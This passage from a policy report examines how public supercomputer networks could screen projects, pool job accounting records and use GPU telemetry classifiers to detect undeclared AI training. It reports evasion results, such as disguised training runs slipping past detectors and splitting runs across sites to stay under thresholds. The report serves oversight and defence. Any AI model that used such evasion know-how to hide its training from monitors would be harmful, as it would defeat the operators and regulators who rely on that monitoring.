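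The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Federated sites that only accept the same users probably do not meet that description. But EuroHPC wants its AI Factories to work together more closely, so its lawyers may eventually have to consider whether the limit applies to them jointly.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the US government considers likely smuggling routes. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. A national research centre in São Paulo or Singapore would not qualify for the exemption, even if all its users were local scientists.

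The rule also removed an export classification for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 as part of a wider rule that the government never enforced. American export policy has thus moved from controlling AI models towards controlling who can use the chips that train them.

### What a proposal can show about danger

An approved proposal does not limit what a job can do, because the scheduler will run any program that an authorised user submits. Egan and Heim acknowledge that cloud companies can collect statements of purpose but will often find them hard to verify. Some companies deliberately prevent themselves from seeing customers' data. Egan and Heim suggest looking instead at the number of chips, the connections between them and the hours used. On a public supercomputer where everyone gets the same type of node, a user's request reveals less about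 the intended use.

Even an honest proposal may leave reviewers unsure whether the work is dangerous. Chemists use toxicity-prediction software to discard harmful compounds, but someone else could use the same predictions to look for poisons. Egan and Heim cite AI for drug discovery as an example of models that raise concerns about biochemical weapons but don't need much computing. A computing threshold set for the largest models would miss them, so human review of small projects is more useful than their size suggests.

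Computer security research can also help both defenders and attackers. NAIRR's first call favoured work on "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI", and testing whether a system is secure usually means trying to break it, as the Louisiana team did with coding assistants. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) invited projects on defence and national security. These networks therefore cannot reject a project merely because its results might be useful to an attacker. Reviewers have to consider who will receive the results, whether the team plans to publish the weights, and whether the team could answer the scientific question with a less dangerous model.

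Universities already have committees that consider such questions for experiments on people and for some work with dangerous microbes. In 2020, Stanford University tried a similar step for AI by requiring applicants for certain research grants to describe how their project might harm society and satisfy a faculty panel before they received the money. A computing network could likewise withhold computing time until a project passed review, though it would need reviewers who understood both the AI and the field in which it might do harm.

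Restrictions on training data could catch some projects that a panel wrongly approved. Custodians of health records already decide who may use them, and custodians of hazardous biological data could require similar approval before anyone trains a model on that data. This would work only for data that are not already public, because researchers can usually upload their own files to a supercomputer.

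### Should the checks be stricter?

Supporters of stricter checks point out that computing time is easier to control than hardware. Heim and Egan argue in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* that a provider can cut off remote access at any moment, but nobody can recall a chip after shipping it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) treats cloud companies as intermediaries through which governments can regulate AI. An article in *Issues in Science and Technology* rejects the charge that such checks are surveillance, because providers would verify customers' identities without reading their files.

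The case is stronger in one respect for public networks than for commercial clouds, because public networks' reviewers already read proposals and a few more questions would add relatively little work. A reviewer can also ask an applicant to explain something odd before any training begins, and may recognise a danger that the rules don't cover.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents American businesses, opposed the draft rule. It called know-your-customer requirements "costly, burdensome (especially to small businesses), and ineffective" at reducing abuse on a large scale, and wanted the government to encourage better ways to detect and limit abuse instead. Its members would have had to pay for the checks, but its concern about cost has some basis. Egan and Heim themselves cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion to prevent financial crime in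 2022, although they expected a scheme for a few very large AI customers to be far lighter.

Break-ins at academic computing systems support the Chamber's doubts about how well screening works, at least against intruders who use honest researchers' accounts. Screening is better suited to catching authorised users who plan to misuse a grant, but the public record of break-ins contains little information about such cases.

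Delays from security reviews would hurt small projects most. British first-time users can start as soon as UKRI approves them, and their projects last three months, so a month-long security review would add a third to the total time. EuroHPC could not keep its promise of access within days if a panel had to meet first.

Checks based on nationality could also cast suspicion on honest people. Many good scientists have studied or worked in countries that Western governments distrust, so Egan and Heim's warning sign about research affiliations could count against them. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after academics and civil rights groups complained of bias against scientists of Chinese origin. Researchers who expect such treatment may avoid foreign partners or sensitive subjects. NAIRR's test of where an applicant is based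 is less intrusive, but it also excludes honest researchers abroad.

A public network could limit these costs by keeping routine checks light and sending only a minority of projects to experts. It would need to choose those projects by subject as well as size, since a small biological model may deserve more attention than a large climate model. To select by subject, it would have to rely on applicants to describe their work truthfully.

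## Can the network add up who trains what?

Applicants may misdescribe their projects, but supercomputers record how much processor time each project uses. A network that collects these records from all its sites can check a project's size without relying on what the team reports. The records are much less useful for showing whether a job trained a model or whether jobs at different sites belonged to the same effort.

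### What the scheduler records

Slurm, the scheduler on Isambard-AI and many other machines, keeps a record of every job. A manual page from LLNL, an American national laboratory, lists fields for the account charged for the job (usually a project), the user, the machine, the number of nodes, and the start and end times. Debian's version of the page adds fields for GPUs and other special hardware, and for the energy the job consumed. According to SchedMD, which develops Slurm, by default ordinary users see only their own records, while administrators see everyone's.

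Slurm does not record which model a job trained, on what data or for what purpose. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) explain in *SIREN* that operators generally know only the names of the job and the program, and that users can easily change both. For a Python program, the record shows only the name of the interpreter, the software that runs Python code. This gap is growing because Python's share of jobs has risen rapidly, at least on the American research network ACCESS. White, DeLeon and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*, think AI is the likely reason for Python's growth on GPUs. AI jobs, which a network most needs to identify, therefore often have the least informative records.

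Some sites also use XALT, a tool that runs a little code before and after each user's program. It records the program, how long it ran and which software libraries it loaded, including Python packages. The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) uses it to track how people use its machines, according to TACC's *XALT*. A deep-learning package in the record suggests AI work, but it doesn't show whether the user was training a model or running a finished one, because researchers use the same packages for both. XALT also misses some types of program, and each site has to choose what to log because recording everything would overwhelm the database.

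Jakobsche and colleagues built a tool called SIREN that also takes a fingerprint of each program. If one character of a file changes, SIREN's fingerprint changes only slightly, whereas an ordinary digital fingerprint changes completely. This lets operators recognise a new version of a known program without reading the code. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 12 volunteers tried SIREN in 13,448 jobs on LUMI, a EuroHPC supercomputer, and it matched some initially unknown programs to known software. The volunteers had no reason to disguise their work, so the trial does not show how well SIREN would identify disguised programs.

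### Pooling the records

The American network has the more complete central record. Its main tool is XDMoD, a database and web portal that University at Buffalo staff run under a five-year, $10 million project, according to the university's *ACCESS Metrics*. XDMoD combines scheduler logs with lists of projects, users and allocations, and its data go back to January 2004. The Buffalo team also collects usage data for the NAIRR pilot, according to Weeden (2024) in *ACCESS Metrics*. XDMoD can also include measurements of how heavily each job used the hardware. *Workload Analysis of Blue Waters* (2017) describes an automatic process that the Blue Waters supercomputer's staff set up to combine such measurements with scheduler logs and library records for every future job.

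ACCESS reports that by June 2026 it had given allocations to 58,952 users and logged 9.7 billion CPU hours. But White and colleagues found that in the network's first 16 months, a tenth of the roughly 11,500 people who ran ordinary batch jobs used about 90 per cent of the computing time. Anyone looking for large training runs could therefore start with little more than a thousand users.

XDMoD's common unit, the credit, is poorly suited to this search. ACCESS's *data catalog* defines one credit as an hour on one CPU of Expanse, a supercomputer in San Diego. Each site sets the rate at which hours on its machine convert into credits. This lets ACCESS compare usage across very different machines, but a total in credits does not show how many arithmetic operations a project performed. To calculate that, staff need the underlying records of which chips a job used and for how long. Nearly every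 site reports basic job records, but not all have reported performance measurements. White and colleagues' figures for Python on GPUs came from a single machine.

In Europe, EGI's member sites send usage records to a central repository in Britain. Some send a record of each job and others send only summaries, according to EGI's *Accounting Repository*. A monthly summary could show that a project used 100,000 processor hours, but not whether it ran one large job or thousands of small ones. EGI's records cover its own federation, while EuroHPC allocates time on its supercomputers separately.

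### From processor hours to training compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argued that cloud companies could use their billing records to estimate the size and type of a customer's job. A customer who rents tens of thousands of AI chips with fast connections between them is probably training a large model. Heim and colleagues interviewed six cloud companies and found that many also collected technical measurements that could refine the estimate. They concluded that a provider could not verify details such as the training data without seeing the customer's code or files.

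The argument about workload size applies well to public supercomputers, where the scheduler keeps the equivalent of a billing record. It is weaker for workload type, because a climate simulation may occupy the same GPUs for as long as a training run.

The calculation of size is simple:

**training compute = processors × seconds × operations per second achieved by each processor**

Suppose a project uses 1,024 GPUs for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and each GPU achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The total is about 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations.

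The scheduler's log records the number of processors and the time, but not the speed they achieved. The speed in the example is about 40 per cent of the peak for an Nvidia H100, and badly written code would run far slower. Heim and colleagues estimated that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days. That is 2.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, about half the speed in the example, so two estimates from the same log can differ by a factor of two. Using the peak speed gives a safe upper limit, and measurements from the chips themselves can narrow the range.

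Now suppose that the project holds the same 1,024 GPUs at three sites.

| Site | GPUs | GPU hours | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 512 | 368,640 | 5.31 × 10²³ |
| B | 256 | 184,320 | 2.65 × 10²³ |
| C | 256 | 184,320 | 2.65 × 10²³ |
| All three | 1,024 | 737,280 | 1.06 × 10²⁴ |

No single site's log shows the total. Site A's administrators would see half of it, and those at B and C would each see a quarter. A central office with all three logs could add them up in seconds if all three used the same identifier for the project. The sum would be only an upper limit for any one model, because the team might have run a separate experiment at each site.

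### How the total compares with legal thresholds

Some governments use training compute as a rough measure of how capable, and therefore how risky, a model may be. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and its developer then has extra duties. The project in the example would reach about a ninth of that threshold. At the same speed, the largest British open-access grant, 1.4 million GPU hours, would provide 2.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the threshold. All of Isambard-AI would need about 53 days to reach 10²⁵.

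The EU threshold would therefore cover few, if any, academic projects, and lower thresholds for sensitive subjects would be more useful. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which Heim and colleagues used as their case study, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a lower one of 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. If the example project were training such a model, the work at each of its three sites would exceed the lower threshold on its own.

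The order also required companies to report very large computing clusters. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) proposed detailed rules for these reports, but President Trump revoked the order four months later. *Beyond Training* (2026) calls the EU's regime the most concrete now in force.

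The EU rules, the former American order and Britain's voluntary approach have all relied on developers to report their own figures. None established an independent technical check, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Public supercomputers have an advantage here because the site's scheduler, rather than the team training the model, produces the record.

Training totals also miss some risky work. A team that downloads a published model and trains it further adds little computing to the log, however capable the resulting model is. A team that runs a finished model does no training, and *Beyond Training* found that running one triggers no duties under any existing threshold.

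### When several sites share the work

Compute structuring means spreading a training run over several providers to stay below a threshold. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that it is becoming more practical because newer training methods reduce communication between distant machines, often by as much as a factor of 500.

Dividing training across sites is not suspicious in itself. Kryś and colleagues note that OpenAI and Google have trained major models across several data centres, partly because no single location can easily supply enough electricity. A university team may have computing time at three public sites because no single site could offer enough.

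*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes that providers report large jobs to one another or to a central body. The reports would carry a customer identifier instead of a name, so that the recipient could add up one customer's work without learning who the customer was. Seferis and Fist think this would probably work, assuming that fewer than ten companies can host the largest training runs, that each company verifies its customers' identities, and that governments can agree on common reporting. They consider agreement between governments the main difficulty.

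A public federation may have dozens of sites, and its projects are much smaller than the training runs Seferis and Fist had in mind, so a reporting threshold meant for the largest companies would not cover them. But the federation approves its projects centrally and can require its sites to report every job. Heim and colleagues considered it relatively easy for one company to notice work spread across its own data centres, since it can see them all. Pooled records would put a federation in a similar position, but it would not see any part of a project that ran on a commercial cloud outside the network.

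The alternatives are more intrusive. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), if divided training made thresholds ineffective, governments might restrict the memory of unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious data transfers, or assign intelligence agencies to find the training. Compared with these measures, adding up existing job records would cost little and disturb few people.

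### Matching people and projects

The office that adds up the records first has to work out which ones belong together. Totals by person would split a team's work among its members, and research groups on the American network have grown, mainly because more graduate students submit jobs. If a professor leads several projects, a total by project would miss their combined use, and ACCESS lets project leaders hold more than one allocation of the same type. The office would have to try several groupings and then ask the team about any surprising total.

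Many American scientists use science gateways, websites that each run all their users' jobs under one shared account, which hides who ran each job. White and colleagues report that 35,185 people ran jobs through 25 gateways in ACCESS's first 16 months, about three times as many as submitted jobs directly. The true number is uncertain because 13 of the gateways supplied no information about their users, and anyone who used two gateways may have been counted twice. These jobs used only 3 per cent of the network's batch computing, so gateways are unlikely to conceal a large training run. They are a bigger obstacle to tracing a small harmful job to a person.

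EGI can match a user's jobs across sites by the name on the user's certificate. The move from certificates to tokens threatens both this matching and the central suspension list, unless the tokens preserve some lasting identifier. Matching across separate networks is harder, because a team with a British grant and a European one would probably appear under a different project name in each network, and someone would have to notice that the two were connected.

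### Why sites and companies hold records back

Cloud companies keep detailed usage records for billing, but no major provider has published exactly how it measures usage. Competition law is an obstacle to sharing these records, and details of a client's training run can also reveal commercial secrets. Heim and colleagues suggest a system that would let companies compare records without exposing the details.

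The American network already receives some information about commercial clouds. Weeden lists CloudBank, a service that gives researchers access to commercial clouds, among the Buffalo team's sources. Such records are more useful if they show which chips a team used and for how long, because nobody can convert the amount on a bill into operations without those details.

Public bodies have the most leverage when they are paying. EuroHPC could require detailed job records when it buys computing time from the AI Gigafactories. The US National Science Foundation has less leverage over companies that contribute computing to NAIRR, since they could withdraw the offer.

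Academic sites have also been cautious about sharing usage data. An early draft of the *Resource Metering Policy* for WLCG, the physics grid that serves CERN, warned that usage figures might expose internal or national priorities. Gordon (2008) explained to the grid's managers in *Interim User Accounting Policiy* that each site could decide whether to send records with users' identities to the central database. A central total based on voluntary reports is least reliable for the sites with the most reason to keep their work private.

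### What data protection allows

A job record with a user's name on it is personal data under European law. EGI's policy limits who may see such records and why. A draft of EGI's *Grid Policy on the Handling of User-Level Job Accounting Data* requires sites to encrypt users' identities before sending them, and to encrypt them differently in each record so that an eavesdropper cannot link one person's jobs. Authorised staff at the centre can look up who ran a job to fix faults or investigate security incidents, and research groups can check how much their own members have used. The draft forbids any use it does not list.

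These rules would let investigators add up a suspect's jobs after a break-in, but they do not clearly allow a central office to routinely calculate every user's training compute to check for misuse. A European network that wanted to do this would have to state the new purpose and tell its users. Some sites already claim broader powers. Under its *privacy policy*, the Edinburgh International Data Facility uploads users' usage to a shared accounting system and reserves the right to monitor their accounts and stored data for breaches of its terms.

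EGI's current privacy notice permits transfers between continents only as European data protection law allows, so a joint European and American total would need legal work as well as compatible software.

The notice also requires EGI to delete or anonymise usage records after at most 18 months. In 2012 the team that ran the repository discovered that it had never applied EGI's retention policy and was keeping users' identities indefinitely, according to slides from EGI. Ferrari, writing for EGI, told users that enforcement would begin on 1 July 2013. Deletion protects people who have done nothing wrong, but it limits how far back an investigator can add up a person's work. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer would want to finish training within about 18 months, so EGI's records would cover most runs only if someone asked for them soon after the run ended.

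## What can monitoring detect while a job runs?

The scheduler's records do not show what a job was computing, so administrators have to watch it as it runs to find out. Most of the authorised users they have caught so far were mining cryptocurrency, and staff usually noticed something odd rather than relying on a specialised detector. In recent tests, researchers have also recognised AI training from a chip's power draw and memory use, with high accuracy when nobody tried to hide it.

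### Mining by authorised users

People mine cryptocurrency by repeating the same kind of calculation for a chance to earn new coins. The main running cost is electricity, and on a research machine somebody else pays for it. Intruders mined on academic machines in 2020, but users with valid accounts had done so years earlier.

In early 2014 someone at Harvard used the university's Odyssey cluster to enter a dogecoin mining contest. The assistant dean for research computing told users by email that the person had permanently lost access to all research computing, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for ‘Dogecoin’ Mining Operation*. Officials declined to comment further, so how they discovered the mining is not public.

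The *Closeout Memorandum* from the US National Science Foundation's Office of Inspector General gives more detail about a case at two supercomputing centres that the foundation funded. One weekend, staff at the first centre noticed unusual activity in a user's account, including an open connection to a site abroad. They cut the connection and considered whether someone had stolen the account. The user falsely told them that the jobs were research. The centre alerted the foundation's other supercomputing centres, and one of them found that the same person had been mining cryptocurrency there too. Both centres froze the accounts of the user's whole research group. The user's institution then found a second currency, Litecoin, on its machines. The user had mined about 78 bitcoins, worth $8,000 to $10,000 according to CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining*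 (2014).

Courts have punished mining at government laboratories more severely. At Russia's nuclear research centre in Sarov, employees connected a supercomputer that was supposed to stay offline to the internet, which alerted the security department, as Morris (2018) reports in *Russia Arrests Nuclear Scientists Who Used a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin*. They had mined mostly at night, on idle computers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019). Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, hired a contractor in January 2018 to help with data archiving and software, and by March police were searching his home. The Australian Federal Police's *Sydney man sentenced for unlawful cryptocurrency mining using CSIRO supercomputers* (2020) reports his sentence.

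| Case | How staff noticed | Cost to the owner | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard, 2014 | Not public | Not public | Permanent loss of access |
| Two US centres, reported in 2014 | Odd weekend activity and a connection abroad | More than $152,000 | No prosecution; an agreed exclusion from federal funding, and community service |
| Sarov, 2017 | An offline machine went online | $17,700 | Three years and three months in a penal colony for one employee, a four-year suspended sentence for another, a $7,000 fine for a third |
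| CSIRO, 2018 | Serious impairment of its systems | At least A$76,000 | 15 months served in the community, including 300 hours of community service |

The Australian contractor mined about A$9,400 worth of cryptocurrency, roughly an eighth of what the mining cost the agency. The American user mined coins worth at most 7 per cent of the value of the computing used.

In the three cases where the detection method is known, staff noticed a side effect of the mining, such as a network connection or a slow system. CERN reports that people who tried to mine on its cloud or on the worldwide physics grid all attracted attention immediately. CERN also caught a user running a large group of virtual machines for a personal programming project. These examples don't show how often mining goes unnoticed, because they include only detected cases.

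Unusual load is easiest to notice when a machine should be idle. EdScoop's *How Clemson keeps cryptominers off its supercomputer* reports that staff at Clemson University in South Carolina saw several nodes of their Palmetto cluster running at full capacity while nobody was using them. Software that combined server and network logs then pointed to cryptocurrency mining, which was being done through a student's hijacked account. In the same article, the security researcher Scott Helme warned that a supercomputer busy with mining "might look very normal". Staff can't spot mining this way when a user runs it inside an approved job during the project's usual hours, because the nodes are expected to be busy then.

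Detecting mining does not always reveal who is responsible. Gabriel (2023), in *Security operations*, describes mining jobs submitted through the European grid itself that used about 100 core-years, equal to 36,500 processor cores running for a day. An administrator at one site noticed an unusual load, and job records led investigators to a single machine in France. The machine had apparent traces of an outside intruder, but the investigators determined that someone had planted them after the incident was reported. Gabriel's account suggests that an insider was trying to mislead the forensics team.

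Other users can also alert staff to misuse. In October 2025, DICC, the computing centre of Universiti Malaya, announced that some users were deliberately misusing its machines. Its staff had been monitoring the activity for some time, and other users had complained that they could not use the computing time they had been given. The announcement, *Unauthorized Usage of HPC Resources* (2025), does not specify how the machines were misused.

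### How a classifier recognises training

Workload classification identifies a job by the pattern of its power use and other measurements. It works for AI training because training is repetitive. In each step, the program runs some data through the model (the forward pass), calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error (the backward pass) and then changes the weights (the optimizer update). Inference needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on it, according to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026).

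Their study, the most thorough test of the idea so far, built its detector in four steps.

1. Software read nine of the GPU's built-in counters once a second. They cover how busy the processor and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data moving in and out of the chip.
2. The researchers cut these readings into short windows, such as 30 seconds, and summarised each window in 166 numbers called features. Thirteen statistics for each counter, such as its average and how much it varied, made up 117 of these. Fifteen more measured how regularly the readings repeated, and the rest captured things such as a steady rise in memory use.
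3. They ran programs of known types and gave the features, with the correct labels, to a learning method called a random forest. It builds hundreds of decision trees, each of which sorts a window through a series of yes-or-no questions about its features, and combines their answers.
4. They tested the finished detector on runs that it had not seen.

Features that describe change over time are essential. Rahman and Tajdari also tried a simpler measure, the amount of arithmetic a program does for each piece of data it fetches from memory. By that measure, 101 of 286 ways of running a model without training it fell within the range typical of training.

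*The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) describes a large academic AI cluster that records GPU measurements every second and matches them to the scheduler's job records, adding negligible load to the machines. The paper uses these records to study wasted electricity, but they could also feed a classifier.

Much of the early work came from an academic cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *The MIT Supercloud Dataset*, Samsi, Weiss and colleagues (2021) published detailed, anonymised monitoring logs from the cluster. They mainly wanted to help operators schedule jobs, save energy and predict failures, but their aims also included identifying policy violations.

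A year later, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) turned part of the data into a public contest. The team had run and labelled 3,430 jobs that trained 26 types of neural network. Contestants had to identify the type from about 60 seconds of readings by seven GPU sensors. Each sample contained 540 readings per sensor, or 3,780 numbers in total. Tang and colleagues reduced these to 28 numbers, with seven measuring how much each sensor varied and 21 measuring how each pair of sensors varied together.

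A random forest using the 28 numbers identified the right type in 93.0 per cent of samples from the middle of a job. Its accuracy fell to 81.8 per cent for the first minute, so a monitor that classified jobs as soon as they started would make more mistakes. The drop may occur because programs begin by loading and preparing data in much the same way whatever they train. The contest was also easy in one respect, because nobody was trying to hide what a job was doing.

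*Decode the Workload* (2025), a study of ordinary processors in computing clusters, found that taking readings more often made it easier to tell types of job apart. More frequent readings also increase the amount of data a site has to store.

### The 2026 tests

Rahman and Tajdari tested whether a detector could tell if a GPU was training a model. They made 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200s that RIKEN uses in Rikyu. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific calculations, video processing and mining. The researchers had disguised 421 of the training runs. The detector was right 98.2 per cent of the time across all the runs. When trained on eight of the GPU types, it did at least as well on the ninth, so a site might not need to retrain the detector whenever it buys new Nvidia chips.

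Disguising training runs lowered the detector's accuracy. Over five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises, tested them, and retrained the detector on the results. The detector then caught every disguise it had been trained on. In the hardest test, an opponent who knew the detector's internal workings used disguises that were new to it. The detector caught between 43 and 87 per cent of those runs, depending on the kind of disguise. It caught at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training runs spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs have to exchange data in distinctive ways.

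This last result is encouraging for a public network, where the largest jobs matter most. But the study used at most eight GPUs at once, while the largest British grant could keep about 320 in use. Rahman and Tajdari expect bigger jobs to remain distinctive, which is plausible but untested. The study also used only Nvidia chips, so Cambridge would need new labelled examples for Zenith, which has AMD processors.

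A bigger concern is the variety of work on a research machine. Only 65 of the 1,404 runs were scientific computing, and a national supercomputer runs far more kinds of program, many written by their users. To test a detector fairly, a site would need to know what a large sample of its own jobs did. *INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026), which describes a system for spotting faults in supercomputers, reports that existing detectors often need better labels than working centres can supply. Misuse detectors face the same shortage of good labels.

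### Can the readings be trusted?

Software reads the GPU's counters, so whoever controls that software can report false values or replay old ones. An ordinary user of a public supercomputer cannot do this because the site's administrators run the monitoring, and the user can change only the program being measured. The readings become doubtful if an intruder gains administrator rights or if a central office does not trust the site that supplies them.

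Measuring a chip's power draw from outside can show what kind of work it is running. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. From five-second recordings, their detector separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on. The optimizer update was especially recognisable because the chip draws power differently during this stage, which is probably limited by memory speed.

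They also tested four disguises. The detector caught three of them at least 99 per cent of the time without having seen them before, and the fourth 48 to 88 per cent of the time. An extra rule raised detection of the fourth to at least 98 per cent, but they wrote the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might work less well against another. All four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. On a machine with fixed allocations, a user who disguised a training run would get less training out of the same grant or need more hours, which the scheduler would record.

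The experiment used a single GPU, but a site would need sensors on thousands, and an outside inspector would need access to the building. This seems excessive for a university centre that already controls its own monitoring. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a third possibility, which is to use timing and memory measurements that remain informative when an inspector can trust neither the computer nor the chip.

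### Ten jobs among ten thousand

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose a network runs 10,000 jobs, of which ten are undeclared training and the rest don't train a model. A detector that correctly classifies 98.2 per cent of each kind would sort them roughly as follows.

| | Flagged as training | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared training | 10 | 0 | 10 |
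| Other jobs | 180 | 9,810 | 9,990 |
| All jobs | 190 | 9,810 | 10,000 |

The detector would find nearly all of the 10 hidden training jobs (10 × 0.982 ≈ 9.8), but it would also raise about 180 false alarms on the other 9,990 jobs (9,990 × 0.018). About 19 in every 20 alarms would concern people who had done nothing wrong. If staff spent half an hour on each alarm, they would need about 95 hours.

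The error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured give a slightly worse result. Their detector recognised 98.9 per cent of training but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of everything else, which would mean about 306 false alarms. These rates are for 30-second windows, however, and a day-long job contains 2,880 of them. An operator who flagged a job because of one suspicious window would flag a great many long jobs. Requiring most of a job's windows to look like training should remove many of these errors, but it would not help with a scientific program that resembles training throughout.

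The detector gives a probability, so an operator can also raise the threshold for an alarm. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more hidden training. If all ten users in the example used the disguise that was hardest to detect in the study, the detector would catch about four of them and still produce 180 false alarms.

The example is simpler than the situation on an AI supercomputer, where many jobs are declared training runs. An alarm there means little until someone compares the job with its approved proposal. If a project asked for time to simulate the climate and now appears to be training a model, it is worth asking why. There will often be an innocent reason, because climate scientists also train models and research plans change. A short email to the project lead would settle many cases, but an explanation alone isn't proof, since the American bitcoin miner also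 gave one when the centre asked.

### Training is not a sign of danger

Telemetry does not reveal a job's purpose, as the Louisiana team's work on coding assistants illustrates. Two groups could train networks of the same size, one on harmless data and the other on data that could help someone make a weapon. A perfect detector would label both jobs as training and give no reason to stop either one.

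It would also miss harmful work that involves no training, such as running a published model to attack other computers, just as a total of training compute would. An unexpected network connection, like the one that exposed the American miner, would be a better warning sign.

Sometimes knowing what software a job runs is not enough to tell whether the job is misuse. In December 2024 the administrators of a shared set of machines for testing programs suspected an authorised user of mining cryptocurrency. *Compile Farm acceptable usage* (van Rijn, 2024) reports that the user was apparently only testing software related to cryptocurrency, and that the administrators were still investigating. They considered banning all such software to avoid confusion, including free programs that used few resources and earned nobody any money. Such a ban is easy to enforce but stops legitimate work. A similar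 ban on AI jobs would forbid whole areas of research because their jobs resemble dangerous ones.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction about treaties between states in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Inspectors might prove that a country stayed under a computing limit when it trained its model, but a separate analysis would still have to show that models below this limit are safe enough. On a public network, the detector can help enforce a rule such as "no training under this grant", but people have to decide which training is dangerous.

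### Inspecting code, data and outputs

Staff would have to look at a job's contents to judge whether it is dangerous. Administrators can already open the files, so the obstacles are mainly legal and ethical.

| What staff examine | What they could learn | What they might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Telemetry | Whether the job is training, inference or something else | Some of the model's design |
| Code | The type of model and the training method | Unpublished ideas and trade secrets |
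| Training data | What subject the model is learning | Patient records or licensed material |
| The model's answers to test questions | What the model can do | The model's abilities, and weaknesses that others could exploit |

Testing a model's answers gives the most direct evidence, but only once the model has learned something. Staff could test checkpoints during a long run and intervene before it finishes. They would need experts to write the tests, and the tests might be sensitive for a model of dangerous biology. Code and data are available earlier, but a reviewer may need days to understand a new method or a dataset of many terabytes.

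The case for inspecting files is that staff cannot answer the most important question from telemetry. A public funder pays for the computing and has some right to know how people use it. Warning users that staff may open their files could also deter people who are willing to lie in a proposal.

Inspecting users' data and models would mostly burden honest users. Rahman and Tajdari point out that inspecting proprietary information in shared clouds raises legal, practical and ethical objections, and present telemetry as a way to avoid reading it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, warn that careless oversight could help governments suppress legitimate activity. On a research network, staff who opened a rival group's files might learn about a discovery before its publication. A hospital might refuse to put its data on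 a machine where outsiders could read it. Each new inspector would also need access to the models being protected from theft.

Telemetry is less intrusive, but it isn't entirely private. The MIT contest showed that seven ordinary sensors can often reveal which type of network a team is training, which a start-up might consider a secret. Faster physical measurements can reveal more. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a network's design, and even its weights, from physical signals. A site that collects detailed readings must therefore protect them too.

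A network could reasonably use telemetry for every job and reserve inspection for a few. Staff would first compare an alarm with the proposal, then ask the team about it, and open files only if the answer did not make sense. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action in an international system. A federation could similarly require both the site and the central office to approve an inspection. This would slow the response to urgent dangers, so the rules would need an emergency exception with a review afterwards. The process would also miss a dangerous project whose telemetry matched its declared purpose, so the network would still depend on proposal reviewers to catch such projects.

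### Public clusters as test beds

Detectors need labelled examples from large, real jobs, and few organisations are able and willing to provide them. Leading AI companies run such jobs but are unlikely to publish details. Independent researchers can label their own jobs but seldom have access to thousands of GPUs. Publicly funded projects that train open models run large jobs and have less reason to keep the details secret.

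One proposal is therefore for public clusters to publish telemetry from such projects in a shared archive, with a description of what each job did. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer, which has more than 10,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, would suit this well. The language model Apertus was trained there, and its weights and training data are already public, so publishing detailed telemetry would disclose comparatively little. Baker and colleagues also call for pilot programmes, and for teams to try to defeat the monitoring technology before anyone relies on it.

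The MIT dataset is a precedent, but it is small by current standards, and its labelled jobs ran on nodes with two older GPUs each. A modern archive could cover training across hundreds of nodes, chips from several manufacturers and, most importantly, the ordinary scientific programs that are likely to cause most false alarms.

Participation would be voluntary, so critics can fairly object that only organisations with nothing to hide would join. A company might also cite its membership as proof of openness while refusing real checks. But the archive would be useful for developing detectors even if it never revealed any misuse. Before switching on a detector, the network could also use the archive to measure how many false alarms its own researchers would face.

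Publishing everything would help people evade detection, since an opponent with inside knowledge was the hardest to catch in the 2026 tests. But the detector improved each time the researchers exposed it to a new disguise. A network could publish ordinary readings, share disguised examples with vetted researchers, and keep the settings of its working detector private.

### Verification built into hardware

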